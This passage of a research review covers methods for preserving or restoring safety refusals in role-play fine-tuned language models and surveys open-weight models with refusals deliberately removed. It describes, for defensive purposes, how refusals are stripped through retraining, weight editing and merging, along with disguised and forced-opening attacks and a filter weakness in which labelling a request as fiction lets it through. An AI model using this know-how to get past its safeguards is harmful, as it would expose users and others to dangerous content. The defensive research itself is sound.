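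The original model's log-probability cancels out of this comparison, so the rule in effect tests whether the unsafe instructions make the answer more likely than the profile alone does. Here they make it about 7.4 (e²) times as likely. Because the instructions call for rudeness and flattery as well as lawlessness, SaRFT can flag an answer for its insulting tone, as it seems to have done with Gaston's, even if the answer contains nothing dangerous.

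Training then combines two losses. The standard cross-entropy loss covers the whole dataset D and teaches the model to give the character's answers:

L_CE = −Σ log p_θ(y | x), summed over D.

(The paper prints an extra factor of p_θ(y | x) before the logarithm, which looks like a mistake.) The KL penalty covers only the flagged examples, D_h:

L_KL = Σ p_θ(y | x) · log [p_θ(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)], summed over D_h.

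Training minimises L = L_CE + λL_KL, where λ sets the strength of the L_KL penalty. Flagged examples count in both losses, so the model still learns from flagged lines by characters such as Freddy Krueger, but less than it would without the penalty.

### What SaRFT achieves

The table shows average refusal rates on AdvBench, HEx-PHI and BeaverTails for the ten characters that Zhao and colleagues studied closely, after training all the weights.

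| Model | Before training | Plain training | Best rival method | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 95.06% | 72.97% | 78.13% | 87.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.31% | 81.31% | 82.70% | 91.98% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.10% | 91.44% | 90.97% | 95.15% |

SaRFT prevented 64% of the loss on Llama, 82% on Qwen and 56% on Gemma. Its role-play scores stayed within 0.3 points of those from plain training on all three models. SPPFT, the best rival method on Llama, freezes the layers that matter most for safety. On Gemma, the models trained with rival methods all refused less than the plainly trained model.

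SaRFT kept even more refusals when used with adapters. Llama refused 93.6%, Qwen 92.9% and Gemma 97.0%, all within about 1.5 points of the original models, though role-play scores were 1.1 to 1.4 points lower than with a plain adapter. Another method, SEAL, trains a separate model to rank examples by safety and quality. It produced slightly more refusals on Llama (93.8%) and Gemma (97.3%), but it needs an external safety dataset and lost more of the role-play improvement. On Llama, SEAL kept 44% of the improvement from a plain adapter, while SaRFT kept 80%. Llama trained with SEAL also refused fewer disguised requests, 65% compared with 80% for SaRFT.

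The researchers also tested two methods that leave the plainly trained Llama unchanged and adjust its word choices as it writes. The stronger one, ROSE, compares each candidate token's probability under a normal prompt and under one that asks for unsafe behaviour, then suppresses tokens that the unsafe prompt makes more likely. It restored refusal to 94.5%, higher than SaRFT, but kept less than half of the improvement in role-play.

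Published answers give some idea of how SaRFT changes a character. When a user asked Gaston about giving his mother bleach, the SaRFT version called the idea ridiculous and warned that it would be extremely dangerous, which is both in character and safe. The SaRFT version of Stephen Hawking declined the question about ammunition in an assistant's flat tone. SPPFT's Hawking was more in character, replying that as a physicist he had no knowledge of firearms.

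Without a test of over-refusal, it remains possible that SaRFT's models also decline more harmless requests.

### Does it matter which examples get the penalty?

To test whether SaRFT's choice of subset matters, the researchers applied the same KL penalty to other subsets of the same size. These are the results for Llama with all its weights trained.

| Examples under the penalty | Refusal rate | Refusal of disguised requests | Role-play score |
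|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | 72.97% | 46.1% | 26.62 |
| Random | 82.86% | 48.4% | 25.64 |
| Only examples that SaRFT did not flag | 82.26% | 51.4% | 25.81 |
| Chosen by SEAL | 81.22% | 58.4% | 26.54 |
| Chosen by Bi-Selection | 82.33% | 59.1% | 26.41 |
| Flagged by SaRFT | 87.08% | 62.5% | 26.91 |

(The paper prints 46.42% and 49.38% for disguised requests in the second and third rows, but the rates for the five disguises average 48.42% and 51.38%.)

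Penalising the model for departing from its original answers on a random subset of the data raised refusal by 9.9 points, about 70% of SaRFT's 14.1-point gain. Applying the penalty only to examples that SaRFT considered harmless worked nearly as well. For direct requests, then, keeping the model close to its original answers on part of the data raises refusal more than choosing the right part does.

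The evidence for selecting examples is stronger on disguised requests, where using a random subset produced only 2.3 points of SaRFT's 16.4-point gain. SEAL and Bi-Selection, which both use outside safety data to pick examples, achieved about three-quarters of that gain. Penalizing random examples also lowered role-play quality by about a point, probably because many of the penalized examples carried the character's voice and posed no risk.

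The table doesn't report how much the results vary across the ten characters, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. It also omits the obvious comparison with a KL penalty applied to every example. If that worked as well as SaRFT, developers could skip the scoring.

### Preference training often lowers safety scores

After teaching a model a character's lines, a builder may want to polish its performance with preference training. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from pairs in which one answer is better than the other. Its loss for each pair is

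−log σ(β[log-ratio of the better answer − log-ratio of the worse answer]).

Each log-ratio compares the model in training with the model it started from, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start both log-ratios are 0, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training moves the log-ratio to +4 for the better answer and −6 for the worse one, the loss falls to 0.31. DPO therefore rewards whatever distinguishes the better answers. If the pairs reflect only how well an answer suits the character, a vivid insult can rank above a dull but decent reply.

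Tang and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, ORPO and SimPO, using RoleBench's rankings of answers. They also tested MODPO and RiC, which combine a reward for role-play with one for safety. In the table, role-play is the average of five scores for knowledge, style and social behaviour, and safety is the average of the SafetyBench scores for offensiveness and bias. All scores are out of 100.

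| Training | Llama-3-8B: role-play | Llama-3-8B: safety | Mistral-Nemo 12B: role-play | Mistral-Nemo 12B: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 59.3 | 55.0 | 67.3 | 64.5 |
| DPO | 61.4 | 47.5 | 68.4 | 59.7 |
| ORPO | 63.2 | 48.2 | 67.5 | 65.4 |
| SimPO | 61.7 | 39.0 | 59.9 | 59.8 |
| MODPO | 57.8 | 45.7 | 62.6 | 56.5 |
| RiC | 58.6 | 47.6 | 64.4 | 60.3 |
| ADMP | 61.8 | 59.4 | 71.1 | 68.0 |
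| ADMP with Coupling Margin Sampling | 63.3 | 64.9 | 64.4 | 72.2 |

The five standard methods lowered the safety score in nine of ten cases, but ORPO raised it by 0.9 points on Mistral-Nemo. Even with a safety reward, MODPO and RiC scored below plain fine-tuning on both safety and role-play in both models.

These numbers are scores on multiple-choice tests, not refusal rates. A model can also lose points because it has become worse at answering multiple-choice questions, and Llama's bias score fell far enough with SimPO, from 63.2 to 32.1, to raise that suspicion. Still, the pattern is consistent enough that a builder should repeat the refusal tests after any preference training, even if the model passed them before.

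### ADMP and Coupling Margin Sampling

The last two rows of the table are for Tang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Dynamic Multi-Preference (ADMP). They first score every answer in RoleBench with two small reward models, one for role-play and one for safety. The safety model is given only the question and answer, not the character. They then write both scores as text before the answer in each training example, and train on about 522,000 examples in this form.

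A model trained with ADMP therefore predicts a role-play score and a safety score before it answers, then writes an answer to match. In a published conversation with the Joker, the predicted safety score was −8.1 for his opening speech about chaos. When the user later asked whether he draws the line anywhere, he said that he won't hurt children, and the predicted score for that reply was 3.0. A Joker given ordinary training replied that he had no use for lines. Developers who use ADMP have to remove the scores before showing answers to users.

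Coupling Margin Sampling adds practice on the riskiest pairings of villain and question, which are rare in RoleBench. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers pick 4,886 examples that are closely tied to the stories of the 21 villains, and give each one its risk-coupling score, G.
2. For each example they draw a safety weight w_s at random. The higher G is, the higher this weight tends to be and the less it varies. The role-play weight is w_u = 1 − w_s.
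3. They turn the weights into target scores. The safety target is always the maximum. The role-play target is R_min + 2w_u(R_max − R_min), so if w_s is 0.9, it lies a fifth of the way up the range.
4. The ADMP model writes 20 answers aimed at these targets. The researchers keep the ones that the safety reward model scores above a threshold, add them to the training data and train again.

When a question closely fits the villain's story, the model's target for role-play quality drops, while the safety target stays the same.

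On Llama, the combination had the best scores in the table for both safety and role-play. Its advantage over ADMP alone came entirely from the bias test, as it scored a point lower on offensiveness. On Mistral-Nemo, the sampling raised safety from 68.0 to 72.2 but cut role-play from 71.1 to 64.4, below plain fine-tuning. The researchers call the loss of role-play quality minimal, which isn't true of this result. The largest drop, from 68.8 to 56.2, was in handling neutral characters in groups, so extra practice on villains may have affected how the model plays other characters.

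Tang and colleagues also had three graduate students hold 250 short conversations with five villains and rank the conversations without knowing which model had written each one. ADMP with the sampling ranked higher on safety and about the same on role-play. This is useful support because it tests what the models write, but the study was small.

The last step may be the most reusable. In the ablation, training on the sampled answers without the predicted scores still did better than plain fine-tuning. A builder with a few dark characters could have the model write many answers to the most dangerous questions for those characters, then train it on the safest answers.

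### Newer methods

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, apply a KL penalty to harmful requests themselves. They start from the idea that a character may change how a model speaks but shouldn't change whether it answers safely. For a harmful request q and a character p, the penalty is

KL(π(· | q) ‖ π(· | p, q)).

During training, a penalty pulls the model's in-character answer towards its answer with no character, which is treated as fixed. The full objective adds direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of safe and harmful answers, and ordinary fine-tuning on harmless requests to limit over-refusal. The training data combined 10,000 preference pairs involving 100 characters likely to weaken refusal, 10,000 pairs with no character, and 15,000 harmless or borderline examples. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this training greatly reduced unsafe answers to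 role-play prompts and preserved general ability.

The method defends against characters in a prompt, so a builder would have to adapt it for role-play fine-tuning. Li and colleagues use the current model's plain answer as the standard. If persona data has already weakened the model's plain refusals, training will match the character's answers to those weaker refusals, so a frozen copy of the original model would be a safer standard. The penalty may also train the model to decline like an assistant when it plays Odile.

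*RefusalGuard* (2026) preserves the patterns of internal activity that support refusal while a model is being fine-tuned, instead of protecting the model's answers. The resulting models resisted attacks about as well as the originals and stayed competitive on their new tasks. The method was designed for fine-tuning in general, not specifically for role-play.

The Kuaishou lab solved a related problem, its 8B model's loss of skill at calling software tools. The lab took a fresh copy of the original model as a student and used the role-play model as its teacher. The student wrote answers to role-play prompts, and each token y_t earned the reward

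log ν(y_t) − log π(y_t),

where ν is the teacher's probability for the token and π is the student's. Tokens that the teacher also considered likely changed almost nothing, while tokens it considered unlikely became rarer. This made smaller changes than training directly on the dialogues.

The student's tool score was 24.8, the same as the original's. It scored 78.5% on resisting attempts to break the role, compared with 74.7% for the teacher. However, it answered only 9.5% of questions about the novel's world correctly, against 34.3% for the teacher, because it rarely produced the right facts during training and so there was little to reward. Training it further to match the teacher's probabilities on such questions raised this to 32.9% with no loss of tool use.

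The same procedure might preserve refusals, since the student starts with all of the original model's refusals. But the teacher in this case already refused well. A teacher that had lost its refusals could train the student to stop refusing too, at least in role-play.

### Setting the strength of the safety term

A small calculation shows what λ does in SaRFT. Suppose the original model opens its answer to some question with "Ha!" 10% of the time, and the flagged example, spoken by Gaston, opens that way. With no penalty, training pushes the probability towards 100%. With the penalty, the combined loss for that one word is lowest at these values:

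| λ | Probability of "Ha!" after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 68% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 33% |

A light penalty hardly restrains Gaston, and a heavy one makes him sound like an assistant on every flagged example. Results are less clear-cut in real training because all the examples share the same weights.

Zhao and colleagues set λ separately for each character, model and training method and give no rule for choosing it, so a builder can't copy one value from the paper. If they chose the values that did best on the test prompts, SaRFT's reported results are somewhat inflated. A reasonable way to choose λ is to train with three or four values, measure refusal, over-refusal and role-play quality on prompts not used in the final test, and use the smallest value that meets limits set in advance.

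Tang and colleagues found similar trade-offs. Safety improved steadily as they raised the safety threshold for sampled answers, but role-play quality fell slightly. One round of sampling gave the best balance, and after several rounds the safety gains began to reverse.

### Larger models

As far as is known, no one has tested a method for keeping refusals during role-play training on an open-weight model with more than 12 billion parameters. The 2026 methods from Kuaishou and from Li and colleagues were tested only on models with up to 8 billion.

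The closest evidence comes from Ibrahim and colleagues' warm 70-billion-parameter model and Wang and colleagues' sycophancy experiment on a 35-billion-parameter model. Both suggest that protections used during training can work in models of this size, but neither model was trained to play a character.

Compute and memory requirements shouldn't prevent a test of SaRFT on a larger model. Scoring needs only a few passes over the data. The KL penalty needs the original model's probabilities, which normally means keeping a second copy of the model in memory, but a builder who trains an adapter can get them by switching the adapter off.

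### Choosing a method

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model already plays the character well from a prompt | Don't fine-tune | Kuaishou found no stable improvement from training Qwen3.5-9B | The prompt itself may weaken refusal |
| The builder can write or generate persona data | Include refusals in the character's voice, each with a similar request that the character accepts | Both Kuaishou models declined more sexual requests and resisted more attacks | Over-refusal, which Kuaishou did not test |
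| The persona data is fixed and contains few refusals | Train an adapter with SaRFT | Refusal stayed within about 1.5 points of the original on three models | Slightly weaker role-play |
| The builder can't score each example | Put a KL penalty on a random 20% to 40% of the data | About 70% of SaRFT's gain on direct requests | Little protection against disguised requests |
| The character needs detailed knowledge of an invented world | Train all the weights with SaRFT, and consider distilling the result into a fresh copy of the original | Kuaishou's adapters learned style but little world knowledge | No one has tested the combination |
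| The cast includes villains | Generate many answers to their riskiest questions and train on the safest | Coupling Margin Sampling raised safety scores on two models | Worse role-play, including by other characters |
| The builder wants to polish the voice with preference training | Add pairs in which an in-character refusal beats a harmful answer, then retest | Standard methods lowered safety scores in nine of ten cases | A safety reward alone may not prevent the loss |
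| The model has more than 12 billion parameters | Start with refusals in the data and an adapter, then try several values of λ | Only indirect | Results from small models may not carry over |

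## Restoring refusals after training

A developer whose role-play model refuses too little doesn't always need to retrain it. A better system prompt takes little effort to try and may be enough. If that fails, the developer can change how the model's next token is selected, repair the weights, or use a second model to check the answers.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out a system prompt, a modified decoding method or an external filter. These remedies only protect users of a service whose operator keeps them on. A developer who publishes the weights therefore has to restore refusals by changing the weights.

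Any method of restoring refusals can make the model refuse harmless requests or play its character poorly. It may also work only on prompts like those the builder used to develop it, so some harmful prompts are worth keeping back for a final test.

### Safety prompts and personas

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, wrote a system prompt that describes an expert called the Safety Monitor. On JailbreakBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, this persona raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%. A much shorter version raised it by only half as much.

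The 53.2% figure matches the result for Qwen2.5-7B with no system prompt, but the table compares each model's default prompt with the safety persona.

| Model | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% → 66.8% | 55.7% → 69.6% | 63.2% → 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.5% → 79.0% | 19.0% → 29.1% | 73.2% → 77.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.5% → 96.0% | 68.4% → 68.4% | 93.6% → 97.8% |
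| R1-Llama-8B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The last two models had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's answers. According to Hu and colleagues, that training included no safety data and removed the original Llama and Qwen models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. They conclude that a persona can only strengthen behaviour the model still has after training. The Freddy Krueger model still refused some harmful requests, so a safety persona could strengthen those refusals, but no one appears to have tested one on a model fine-tuned for role-play.

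Expert personas also lowered models' accuracy on the MMLU exam, from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest persona and 66.3% with the longest. A longer safety persona may therefore strengthen refusal but make a model less accurate on knowledge questions.

Adding a safety persona can also make the model break character. A model playing both Odile Marsh and a Safety Monitor may start lecturing visitors about lamp oil safety. The safety persona may fade as the conversation goes on, as the prompted characters did in tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, leaving only the role-play model's weakened refusals. The builder should therefore repeat the harmful prompts late in a long conversation.

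### Refusing in character

Liao, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Stay in Character, Stay Safe*, classify stock refusals as safe but out of character. Their system adds written advice to the prompt without changing the model's weights. The advice includes rules for every character, rules for the character being played, and examples of good answers. For each question, the system selects the most relevant rules and examples.

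Suppose a model plays Dominic Vane, a well-dressed con artist who robs only the rich, and a user asks him for an email that would trick pensioners into revealing their bank details. The general rule is to give no usable help with fraud. A rule specific to Dominic might be that he declines out of vanity and never suggests another method. He could answer, "Pensioners? By email? I once sold a duke his own racehorse, and you bring me this. No. Pour me something and I'll tell you about the duke."

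A worse answer would be, "Never by email. Call in person, they trust a good coat." It sounds just as much like Dominic, and he still doesn't write the email, but he gives advice on robbing pensioners. A judge that only checks whether he declined could miss the advice.

One of the paper's examples has a similar flaw. A user who wants an enemy to suffer asks Freddy Krueger for an undetectable poison. Freddy mocks him and gives no recipe, but tells him to use his claws instead. Liao and colleagues count this as a success, although the character encourages violence against someone the user described as a real target.

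The system develops its advice by having an attacker model write harmful requests suited to the character and a defender model answer them. A judge checks each answer for safety and consistency with the character. When an answer fails, the system creates new rules and corrected examples. When the defender succeeds, the attacker changes its approach.

| Measure | Kimi-K2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play score | 24.6 → 35.4 | 23.4 → 35.6 |
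| Refusal of direct harmful requests | 96.1% → 97.4% | 97.2% → 97.8% |
| Refusal of disguised requests | 62.5% → 78.3% | 79.6% → 84.0% |

Without the attacker, Kimi-K2 refused only 66.1% of disguised requests, so most of the improvement came from searching for new weaknesses. Removing the examples hurt the voice most, cutting the role-play score from 35.4 to 26.5, while removing the rules did more damage to refusal. Because the advice is plain text, a builder can also move it between models. Advice developed with GPT-5.2 raised Kimi-K2's refusal of disguised requests to 70.2%.

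These results are encouraging for capable models, but they don't show that the method can restore refusals that training has weakened. Both models already refused nearly all direct requests, and neither had gone through role-play fine-tuning. (The paper calls both proprietary, but Kimi-K2 is open-weight.) The disguises in the table were encoded text and coding tasks, so the scores are little evidence of how the models would handle requests hidden in a story. Even after 1,000 rounds of practice, the defender refused only 76% of the strongest attacker's requests. The reported tests also don't measure over-refusal.

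*RoleCDE* (2026) found that role-playing models tend to make the conventionally moral choice even when it conflicts with the character's values. If Dominic declines because fraud is wrong, he is out of character even in his own voice, though less obviously than if he sounded like an assistant. The builder can check for this by giving him harmless dilemmas within the story, such as whether to cheat a rival at cards, before and after restoring refusals.

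Sometimes the user's safety should take priority over staying in character. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) includes rules for a game villain who stays threatening during fictional conflict but de-escalates at once if the player gives an explicit real-world safety signal, such as an agreed safeword. The villain fails if he turns into a helpful assistant or ignores the signal. If a user tells Dominic that he has lost his savings to a fraudster and can't go on, replying with another story about the duke would be a serious failure.

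### Changing how the model chooses words

ROSE, a generation-time method, leaves the weights alone and penalises tokens that are likely under a prompt asking for unsafe behaviour. A simplified version gives each token t the score

log p(t) − α · log p_unsafe(t),

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a model would open its answer to a harmful request with "Easy" 60% of the time and "No" 30% of the time. Under the unsafe prompt, these figures are 90% and 5%. If α is 0.5, "No" becomes about twice as likely as "Easy".

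Zhao and colleagues applied ROSE and a related method, Self-CD, to their plainly trained Llama-3 characters.

| Version of Llama-3 | Refusal of direct requests | Refusal of disguised requests | Role-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.1% | 78.8% | 21.50 |
| After role-play training | 73.0% | 46.1% | 26.62 |
| With ROSE | 94.5% | 72.2% | 23.67 |
| With Self-CD | 77.5% | 54.8% | 24.28 |

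ROSE restored most of the lost refusals, even on disguised requests, but kept only 42% of the role-play improvement (the paper says about 50%). Self-CD kept 54% of the improvement but restored few refusals.

ROSE weakens role-play, probably because it makes the same correction on harmless questions. If the unsafe prompt also makes Gaston's boasts more likely, ROSE suppresses them, and he would sound flatter in ordinary conversation. Applying ROSE only when a filter suspects a harmful request might avoid the problem. The method also takes roughly twice as much computation, because the model processes each token under two prompts.

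### Repairing the weights

One way to repair the weights is to add back the difference between a safe model and an unsafe one. RESTA, a 2024 method by Bhardwaj and colleagues, works this way. The builder deliberately trains a copy of the original model on harmful answers, then calculates

θ_repaired = θ_role + λ(θ_original − θ_unsafe),

where each θ is a full set of weights and λ sets the strength of the repair. The unsafe copy is itself a hazard, so the builder should never release it.

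In a simplified example, a model has one weight for refusal and one for voice. The original model's weights are (1.0, 0.2) and the unsafe copy's are (0.4, 0.3), so the difference is (0.6, −0.1). Adding λ times this difference to a role-play model at (0.5, 0.9) gives (1.1, 0.8) if λ is 1, which restores refusal and slightly weakens the voice. If λ is 3, the result is (2.3, 0.6), which probably means a timid character with less personality. Real models don't separate refusal and voice so neatly, which makes λ harder to choose.

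Another option is to train the model further on refusals, which may take very little data. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired models by training each one for ten passes on a single example, a short refusal to explain how to bypass security checks. Llama-3.1-8B originally gave harmful answers to 1.5% of test requests. Ordinary training on database queries, maths or dialogue summaries raised this to between 7.6% and 30.9%. Training on the single refusal then lowered it to 0% in every case, and performance on the new tasks hardly changed.

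Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing how training on different refusals would change the model's weights. The changes largely overlap, so training on one refusal pushes the model in nearly the same direction as training on many. Adding more examples improved safety only slightly and noticeably worsened the model's performance on the task it had learned. In a role-play model, the equivalent would be damage to the character's voice.

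The choice of example also affected how often the model gave harmful answers. In a Llama-2 model that gave them to 95.2% of requests, an example of a general refusal reduced the rate to 0.3% or less. An example of refusing adult content reduced it to 8.2%, and one of refusing hate and harassment reduced it to 12.4%. These rates combine all subjects, so they don't show which example best protects against sexual content.

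The repaired Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original, which could mean that it had become too cautious. Developers who use this method should run the over-refusal test straight away.

A later test showed that one example isn't always enough. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained two models on harmful answers and then tried several repairs. The table shows the share of safe answers to harmful requests from outside the training data.

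| Model and harmful training | No repair | RESTA | One refusal | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 100 examples | 18% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 500 examples | 10% | 15% | 67% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1,000 examples | 11% | 8% | 13% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 100 examples | 3% | 10% | 36% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 500 examples | 5% | 3% | 53% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 1,000 examples | 2% | 3% | 2% | 100% |

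Zhang and colleagues had reported full recovery even after 1,000 harmful examples. The two teams used different harmful data and tests, so it's hard to say why their results differ so much. Persona data is usually much milder than either team's harmful data, so the repairs after ordinary training are probably a better guide to how far one safety example can restore a role-play model's refusals.

Li and colleagues' own method, TRACE, trains a small adapter to work on models with different amounts of damage. It alternates between two steps. It first trains a copy of the original model on a mixture of harmful and ordinary data, which gradually makes the copy less safe. It then freezes the copy and trains the adapter to restore refusals while keeping performance on ordinary tasks. The builder can then add the adapter to any model trained from the same original. When Li and colleagues mixed harmful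 examples into ordinary training data, models repaired with TRACE still gave safe answers at least 94% of the time, and their task scores stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired models' scores.

TRACE looks like the strongest of these repairs, but its ordinary tasks were summaries, database queries and maths, where the voice of the answer hardly matters. Anyone adapting it for role-play would need to add in-character answers to the ordinary data. Otherwise, the adapter might restore the assistant's voice along with its refusals. Li and colleagues also leave over-refusal and borderline requests to future work.

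No published study appears to have tested whether any of these repairs still works after further role-play training. Persona data weakened the model's refusals once, so more of it could well weaken them again. It is safest to assume that every new round of training needs a new repair and a new test. With TRACE, repeating the repair would take little extra work because the builder can reuse the adapter.

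### Training a safe role into the model

*Beyond Refusal Patterns* trains a model to take on a particular character instead of teaching it refusals one by one. The researchers had the language model Qwen3-Max invent a character who is honest, kind, polite and good at most tasks. Responding as that character, Qwen3-Max then answered 609 questions from personality and values surveys and declined 240 harmful requests.

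A model might simply memorise the artificial format of survey questions, so the researchers also turned them into everyday scenes. For example, the statement "I make friends easily" became a question about meeting neighbours after moving house. They trained the model on the answers with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, leaving out the character's description so that the model would behave in character without being prompted to.

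The researchers trained the comparison models on the same harmful requests, paired with ordinary refusals, and added enough general chat to match the amount of text. The table lists results for ordinary refusals first and the safe role second. In the forced-opening test, the researchers made each answer begin with an agreeable phrase to see whether the model would still avoid harmful content.

| Model | Harmful answers | Harmful answers after a forced opening | Harmless prompts fully answered |
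|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 15.3% → 8.7% | 42.6% → 16.5% | 30.0% → 54.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, pretrained | 7.7% → 1.8% | 65.1% → 23.3% | 24.4% → 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, pretrained | 14.1% → 14.4% | 41.3% → 19.6% | 24.0% → 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 20.6% → 21.9% | 17.2% → 28.6% | 26.4% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.9% → 3.5% | 6.7% → 1.9% | 56.8% → 66.4% |

The safe role worked well on two of the pretrained models. Its advantage after a forced opening suggests that the model had learned more than a stock first sentence. The two Instruct models are closer to what a role-play builder starts with, since they had learned to refuse before this training. On those models, the safe role led to slightly more harmful answers than ordinary refusals did in the standard test, and the forced-opening results were mixed.

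Over-refusal is the main problem with both kinds of training. The safe role reduced it, but even the best model in the table fully answered only about two-thirds of the harmless prompts.

On LRC-4B, a small model that the researchers also tested, training in the role was more effective than describing it in a prompt. The prompt lowered harmful answers from 37.2% to 33.0%, while training lowered them to 18.8%. Prompts were more effective in the tests by Hu and colleagues, who also built their expert personas into an adapter that was turned on only for suitable questions. With the adapter, average refusal across their three safety tests rose from 60.3% to 63.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and didn't change in Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts raised it to 67.3% in Qwen and 62.0% in Llama.

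No one appears to have tried the safe role on a model already trained for role-play. Training on it might replace the character with the polite person in the data, which would be a particular problem for Gaston, who is vain and rude. A builder could instead write the survey answers and everyday scenes for Gaston, keeping those traits but having him refuse to help anyone commit a crime.

### Filters outside the model

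A filter is a separate model that reads the conversation and flags answers that break the rules. Many filters come with a fixed list of harms, which won't match a builder's own content rules. Newer filters can read a written policy, so the builder can give them those rules.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply such policies. It has 1,000 conversations on ten subjects, including sexual content, with three policies for each conversation. The simplest policies have about 16 rules, each of which applies independently of the others. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest also uses invented concepts that the model has to learn from the policy. The table shows how often a model identified exactly the right set of broken rules.

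| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The middle column matters most for role-play because rules about what content is allowed have many exceptions. For instance, a villain may insult the user's character unless the user has asked him to stop. Checking one rule at a time made the open-weight GPT-OSS-Safeguard far more accurate on such policies, though it takes more computation.

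These scores understate how useful a filter can be. Each conversation broke five or six rules on average, and missing one of them counted as a failure. But a service can block an answer after finding a single serious violation. Models newer than GPT-5.5 may also do better.

The types of error are more worrying for fiction. Zhang and colleagues found that models often matched keywords without accounting for who was speaking or whether the speaker endorsed the idea. GPT-5.5 sometimes attributed a view to the chatbot when the chatbot had denied holding it or had attributed it to someone else. In a novel about a segregated town, a filter like this could block a racist sheriff's dialogue even though the author condemns him. Models also applied exceptions too readily when a single phrase suggested one, so a user might get a harmful request past the filter by calling it fiction.

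A builder should therefore test the filter on permitted villain dialogue as well as on harmful answers. When the filter flags an answer, showing a stock warning breaks the scene just as an assistant's refusal would. The service can instead hold the answer back, have the model write another one in character, and check that too. If the second answer also fails, a plain refusal is better than a third attempt.

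## Deliberate removal of refusals and what withstands it

A builder can restore the refusals that role-play training weakened, but anyone who downloads the model can deliberately remove them. They can do this in three main ways. Retraining teaches the model to comply with requests it used to refuse. Editing changes the weights directly to weaken the internal pattern behind refusals. Merging combines the weights of a model whose refusals have already been removed with those of another model.

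### How many stripped models there are

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, has the most recent count of models stripped of refusals. The company searched a large model-sharing site and found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies (about 2.4 per original), which run more easily on ordinary computers.

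Deleting one upload therefore doesn't remove the model. If the site deleted all 3,471 originals, the 8,164 copies would remain, many of them in other people's accounts. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, an average of more than nine each, compared with about two for each of the remaining originals.

Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so action against a few copiers would probably reduce the supply more than action against a few producers. One of the three has since disappeared from the site along with its 936 copies, but 10a Labs reports that the same models are still available elsewhere.

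Removing a model's refusals no longer takes much expertise, and production of such models sped up after an automated tool appeared in late 2025. Before then, people published about 89 new original models of this kind a month. Over the next four and a half months, the average was about 338 a month, and the number of producers rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

Two earlier studies produced quite different totals. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started with about 1,200 known examples and trained a classifier to find more by following links between models and their training data. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched for keywords in the names, tags and descriptions of uploads.

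| Study | Data up to | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 originals, plus 8,164 copies | Models that someone deliberately stripped |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Any model without safeguards, including merges, compressed copies and models that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Uploads that matched the keywords, including copies |

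Lin and colleagues' total includes pretrained models that were never taught to refuse. One of these, the first Mistral 7B, had about 20 million downloads, far more than a typical model with its refusals removed. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", so the resulting total may include character models whose makers weren't trying to remove refusals. The count of 3,471 originals is the best measure of how often people have removed refusals from a model, while the larger totals are closer to the number of files available.

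All three studies relied heavily on what uploaders wrote about their models, so they would miss a model whose refusals had been removed if it had a bland name and no description. 10a Labs also had GPT-5 sort 17,727 candidates in a single pass, without checking its accuracy against human labels.

### What people use them for

10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend a model stripped of its refusals. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document processing 16% each. Sexual role-play accounted for 76 projects and sexual storytelling for 16, together about 6% of the total. Most of these looked like small personal projects. The true share used for sexual role-play is probably higher, because people can also use general chatbots for it.

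The company classed 411 projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. Its definition covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, which could include some lawful sexual fiction. It considered the other 75% ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The 25% is a rough estimate of the share of projects with an openly harmful purpose. It doesn't measure the share of users who do harm, since most private use leaves no public code.

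Lin and colleagues found 52 websites and 229 public software projects that ran on models without safeguards. Unrestricted chat was the most common use of the projects, and some also supported erotic role-play and storytelling. On three underground forums, users mainly wanted such models for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. The researchers also found prohibited sexual content involving minors.

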